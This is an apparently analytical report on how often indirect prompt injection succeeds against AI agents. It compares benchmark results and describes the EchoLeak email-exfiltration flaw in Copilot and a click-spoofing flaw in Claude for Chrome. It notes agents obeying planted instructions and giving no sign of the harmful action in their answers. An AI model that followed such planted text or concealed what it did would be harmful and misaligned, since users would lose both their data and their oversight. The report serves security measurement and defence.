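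Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the first 21 models. Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later, had the lowest rate, at 2.4%, and Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 91.4%. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.

The table sets some of these rates beside results from the models' own developers.

| Model | Developer's test | Result | FrontierBreach |
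|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 tries | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, one set of scenarios | Below 4% | 33.3% (Sol version) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Copies of itself, up to 320 tries | 34% | 4.3% |
| Beam | One fixed text, one try | 3.1% | 72.9% |

PromptArmor's rates aren't always higher than the developers' own. Gemini 4 Argon did much better in FrontierBreach than in Google DeepMind's experiment, where it faced a very capable attacker with hundreds of tries. GPT-5.6 did much worse in FrontierBreach than against GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used to train it. The GPT-5.6 result fits the concern that a model can learn to resist one attacker without becoming equally resistant to others, although the tasks also differed.

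The two tests also rank the models differently. Inkling was far more vulnerable than Beam to the fixed text in MirrorDojo (43.4% against 3.1%), but in FrontierBreach, PromptArmor reports 39.0% for Inkling and 72.9% for Beam. For someone choosing between the models, the more useful test is the one whose tasks and attacks more closely resemble their own situation.

Small differences near the top of PromptArmor's ranking are uncertain. Every published percentage is consistent with a total of 210 results. The leaderboard is labeled "k=5", which could mean 42 scenarios run five times each, or 210 scenarios in which the attacker had five tries. The published intervals, such as 10.0% ± 4.2 points for Fable 5.2, are about as wide as 210 independent results would give. But if there are only 42 scenarios, repeated runs of the same scenario will tend to have the same outcome, and the interval for Fable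 5.2 could be as wide as ±9 points.

The result for Fable 5.2 may also reflect its safeguards, not just the underlying model. Fable shares that model with Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). These might block a request to install ransomware, whether it came from the user or an attacker, without helping against a planted request to forward an ordinary file.

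PromptArmor works in AI security and vendor risk, so alarming results are good for its business. It also promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it has a reason to favor attacks that work. Developers have the opposite incentive. Results that go against their publisher's interest therefore deserve somewhat more trust. These include PromptArmor's 2.4% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic's admission about malicious instructions, and Reflection's statement that a persistent attacker could usually succeed.

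FrontierBreach and MirrorDojo differ in their tasks, attacks and agent software, so nobody can tell from the published rates which of these accounts for the gap between 3.1% and 72.9%. Better-controlled experiments would help more than guesses about motives. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method that isolates individual variables, based on a study of 14 models. Running PromptArmor's cases in Mirror, with the policy on and off, would be a good start.

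### EchoLeak and other flaws in real products

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's email and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outside attacker could send an employee an email, and if Copilot later retrieved it while answering a question, private information could reach the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

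EchoLeak resembles the mail case, but it targeted a product that many companies were paying for. For the attack to succeed, Copilot had to retrieve the email, the filters had to miss it, the model had to follow its instructions, and the data had to leave the organisation. A benchmark might test these stages separately or skip some of them. One working demonstration is enough to prove that the whole attack could work with Microsoft's protections in place.

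Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The severity score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow. It isn't a probability and can't be compared with an attack success rate.

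The case shows that Copilot was vulnerable in 2025, but because of the repair, it does not show that the same attack would work now. Other routes of attack may remain.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that the attacks share one underlying flaw. One of the teams, from the company Manifold Security, found that another extension in a user's browser could get Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated this high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

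Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click had really come from the user, so another extension could fake one. The harm resembles that of a prompt injection, but no planted text had to persuade the model, so a model with a perfect score on every injection benchmark would have been just as exposed. Developers can fix a missing check like this with ordinary code, whereas David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. Lists of "attacks on AI agents" that count both kinds together are therefore a poor measure of either.

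### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers found EchoLeak and the Claude for Chrome flaw before criminals were known to have used them. There is less evidence about real attackers. Google's scan of web pages found that malicious injections were becoming more common but were not sophisticated. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents.

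Criminals' interest in such tools makes a rise in attacks more likely, but it doesn't show that the tools work. A scan of the web doesn't show whether attacks work either, because it counts planted texts and not the agents that read or obeyed them. One text on a page that thousands of agents visit could do more damage than many texts on pages that no agent opens.

Turning recorded cases into a success rate would require several numbers that nobody has published:

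reported cases = exposures × success rate × share detected × share disclosed

Public cases alone are not enough to calculate how often attacks succeed, because the rate also depends on how many times agents read attackers' text. Suppose ten successful attacks become public in a year, victims detect one success in ten, and one detected success in ten becomes public. That would mean about 1,000 attacks succeeded. The success rate would be 1% if agents read attackers' text 100,000 times that year, but one in a million if they read it a billion times.

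The share of attacks that are detected is probably well below 100%. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answer gave no sign of the attack in about half of the attempts where it took the harmful action. A real user might never learn of such an attack. A company can also miss an attack because its logs don't record enough to reveal it.

Disclosure is also selective. Researchers publish the attack that worked but seldom say how many failed, so even a detailed account of a product flaw rarely gives enough information to calculate a success rate. Companies can repair a cloud service without telling customers, and victims may prefer not to admit a leak. A well-known product attracts more researchers, which can make it look more dangerous than an obscure one that nobody has examined.

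Developers could produce much better estimates from their own services by counting how often agents read outside text, having people review a random sample of those sessions, and publishing the number of sessions reviewed and hijacks found. A sample of 10,000 sessions with no hijacks would put the rate below about 0.03% per session, provided the reviewers could recognise an attack. This would measure how often users are harmed under current conditions, and developers would need to repeat it as attackers changed their methods.
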